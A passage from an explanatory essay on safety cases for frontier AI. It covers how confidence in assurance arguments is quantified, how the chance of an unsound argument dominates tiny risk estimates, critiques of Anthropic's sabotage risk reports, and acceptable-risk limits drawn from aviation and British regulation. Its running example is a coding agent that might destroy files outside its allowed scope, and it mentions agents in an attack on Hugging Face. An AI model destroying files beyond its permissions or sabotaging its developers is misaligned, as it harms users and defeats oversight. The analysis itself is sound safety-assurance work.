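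More elaborate methods can also give implausible results. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence and got such results from every one by changing the proposers' own examples. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes several of these tests. In one, a system is considered safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 85 to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. A method this insensitive to missing hazards would be dangerous for AI, where missing hazards are the main worry.

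Another test concerned methods that average the confidence in the sub-claims. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby now reject multiplying and adding doubts for general use, because both methods produce very low figures for any large case and depend little on how the argument works. Their new method bases the calculation on why a claim has several sub-claims. If the sub-claims cover separate parts of a system, a weighted average may be suitable. If they support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing and code analysis might, confidence can increase from the sub-claims to the conclusion. The method then multiplies the result by the confidence in the assumptions behind the step. In the hazard example,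 this gives 76.5 per cent when the list is 85 per cent likely to be complete, and almost zero when it is almost certainly incomplete.

They consider the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because when a body of evidence is divided, each part should justify less confidence than the whole. That is reasonable if the assessors are honest and careful, but a developer who wants a particular answer could still divide the case in a way that produces it. The method also assumes that people have already judged the argument sound, since averaging could otherwise conceal one very weak claim among twenty. The number is therefore useful for comparing sound arguments and finding their weaker parts, but it does not show that an argument is sound.

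If a decision depends on a probability of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating that probability in the claim and arguing for it, as the coding agent's case does with its 3 per cent. Confidence in the case is then a separate quantity. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster's prediction that tomorrow will be sunny, which depends on how often such forecasts have been right.

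A developer can often be more confident in a claim by making it weaker. Few people would be as confident that the agent will never destroy an outside file as they would be in the 3 per cent bound.

A good safety case can also justify stronger conclusions from the same test record. Bloomfield and Rushby use this idea to explain how regulators can certify aircraft for far more flying hours than anyone could test. If the case justifies 95 per cent confidence that the software has no critical faults, then after n hours without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. Regulators can then let a few aircraft fly for the first months and use their record to justify more flying. For the coding agent, most of the prior confidence would have to come from the gateway and the restrictions around it, because nobody has comparable design evidence for a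 large neural network.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that anyone who estimates a very small risk has to allow for this. By the rules of probability,

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm | sound) + P(unsound) × P(harm | unsound),

where "sound" means that the argument for the small risk is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula for refining a risk estimate with the confidence in a safety case.

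Suppose a developer claims a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. A reviewer finds the argument convincing but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk would be 1 per cent. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01,

or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer did more calculations and lowered the claim to one in a billion, the total would hardly change.

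The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, made a mistake of this kind. They assumed that one of the bomb's lithium isotopes would not contribute significantly to the explosion. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Their arithmetic may have been correct, but it relied on a false assumption about the bomb. The gateway proof that overlooked links to outside folders had the same weakness.

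Reviewers have to estimate both the chance that an argument is unsound and the risk if it is, and they may disagree about each. The risk need not be high, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, the coding agent might rarely destroy files even if the proof about the gateway were worthless.

The formula also shows where further work would help most. If the reviewer in the example wanted a total risk of about two in a million, the developer could try to gather enough evidence to reduce the chance of an unsound argument from 1 per cent to one in 10,000, but that seems hardly achievable for a complicated case. Alternatively, the developer could make disaster less likely even if the argument fails, for example by keeping a separate backup that the coding agent cannot reach. A backup helps against mistakes that nobody has thought of, as long as they don't affect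 the backup too.

### What developers claim about their own models

Anthropic has published several arguments of this general kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. That report covers several kinds of catastrophe.

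METR reviewed the report's section on models that automate research and development, where Anthropic had again concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. The reviewers, who had also seen some non-public material, write in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. They criticise the rigour of the overall argument and Anthropic's interpretation of some results. The review increases the probability, in the formula, that the argument is unsound, but it does not show that the risk was high, because an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion.

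Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Reviewers are more likely to look for serious defeaters if someone besides the developer has a say in choosing them.

Anthropic states these conclusions in words, and one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand while another takes it to mean one in ten million. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. They also mention the opposite error, made before the Challenger disaster, when NASA managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. A range of probabilities with the reasons for it would probably avoid both mistakes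 better than a single figure or an adjective. It would also let a reader put the developer's claim into the formula.

OpenAI took up safety cases for training as well as deployment in September 2026. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had shown why safety cases are needed before deployment, since the agents involved were still being evaluated.

Companies that build on these models have even less evidence to work with. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The company would need a safety case for the agent as part of its own case for the robots, but frontier developers do not currently supply one. The paper uses a possible version based on published work from Google DeepMind. It also examines the company's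 plan to withdraw the agent if something goes wrong, and objects, among other things, that the agent's code might already be in robots that customers have bought.

The same study warns that people increasingly use AI to write safety cases under time pressure. These safety cases may read well even if nobody who relies on them understands them. The study therefore calls for the person who approves a release to explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence turned out to be weaker, and list what they do not understand. An executive approving the coding agent might not need to follow the proof about the gateway, but would need to know that the proof covers only deletions.

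### How small the risk has to be

Even if everyone accepts that the coding agent has at most a 3 per cent chance of destroying an outside file in its first 100 tasks, someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. For cars and aircraft, engineering standards specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much checking was enough.

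METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies that are meant to keep the risks of advanced models at "an acceptable level". Developers mostly interpret that level using capability thresholds, which trigger stricter safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster, but it does not limit that probability. Two models with the same dangerous ability can pose very different risks if one company guards its model much better.

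In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. Companies would first set a limit on risk, such as how much a model may increase the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. They would use this limit to choose capability thresholds, then rely mostly on those thresholds in practice, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The three researchers thought that regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

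Regulators have so far done this only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its risk definitions from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, but sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. The European code of practice asks developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, called for mandatory national rules in the United States, but wanted them based on capabilities.

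Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers. For members of the public living near a hazardous site, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The HSE considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It has proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site be treated as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

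Fifty deaths is close to California's definition of a catastrophe, so the two can be compared. Suppose the one-in-a-million risk from the previous example is a yearly risk of an accident on this scale. With a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, the total is about one in 10,000 a year, or half the British limit for a chemical plant. With a 5 per cent chance, it is about five in 10,000, or two and a half times the limit, even though the developer's claimed risk is 200 times lower than the limit. Barrett and colleagues thought 95 per cent confidence would be very hard to justify even for a small part of a safety case.

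Limits on the risk to an individual don't transfer well to disasters that could affect everyone. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all of humanity, each person's risk would be within the British limit for members of the public. Yet the expected number of deaths would be about 800,000 a year, and if the disaster happened, no one would be left to learn from it.

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a different rule, which may be easier to adapt. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that such a failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. The acceptable rate therefore depends on how much the fleet will fly. If customers give the coding agent a million tasks, the same rule would require a failure rate well below one in a million. If they copy it into thousands of other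 products, the limit would have to fall accordingly.

### A fixed limit or a comparison of costs

A developer knows a fixed limit in advance and cannot easily relax it when a competitor is about to release a similar product. A fixed limit also protects people who share the risk but not the profit. But any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, and a strict limit can keep a system out of use even if the existing alternative is more dangerous. For example, it could block self-driving cars that would cause some deaths but save lives overall.

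The alternative is to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose each destroyed file costs a customer a million dollars. A 3 per cent chance of that loss is an expected loss of $30,000. Another 10,000 clean tests would reduce the bound to 1.5 per cent and save up to $15,000. If these tests cost $5,000, including the cost of the delay, they are worth running. Halving the bound again would take 20,000 more tests, which would cost $10,000 and save at most $7,500, so the developer should stop before running them.

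This calculation treats the upper bound as the actual risk and leaves out the possibility that the argument is unsound, which more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce. The result also depends on who does the calculation. A company bears most of the losses from delay, whereas other people may suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the company has an incentive to stop testing early. But delay can also harm outsiders, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI could help find.

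The British rules combine the two approaches. Above the upper limit, a company normally may not run the risk, whatever the benefits. Below it, the company has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This seems sensible for the coding agent, as does Assurance 2.0's similar principle that less critical systems need less demanding evidence.

Both parts of this scheme become difficult when the possible loss has no upper limit, a case that reminded Brcic and Yampolskiy of Pascal's wager. The developer would never stop testing, because any reduction in the risk would justify more of it. But waiting may also lead to an infinite loss. If there is even a tiny chance that an AI system would prevent some other catastrophe, then by the same reasoning the developer should release it immediately. With an infinite loss on each side, the developer can't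 decide by comparing them.

A fixed limit avoids this by treating some probabilities as too small to affect the decision. Where to set the limit is a choice about values, and no safety case can show which limit is right. More practically, the survey agrees with Yampolskiy that people need an option to "undo" what an AI system has done. If the coding agent's customers can restore every lost file, the loss is finite and usually small, and the developer can reasonably compare it with the cost of more tests. But the survey defines a catastrophe as a state from which there is no return, so the undo option has to work before the damage reaches that point.
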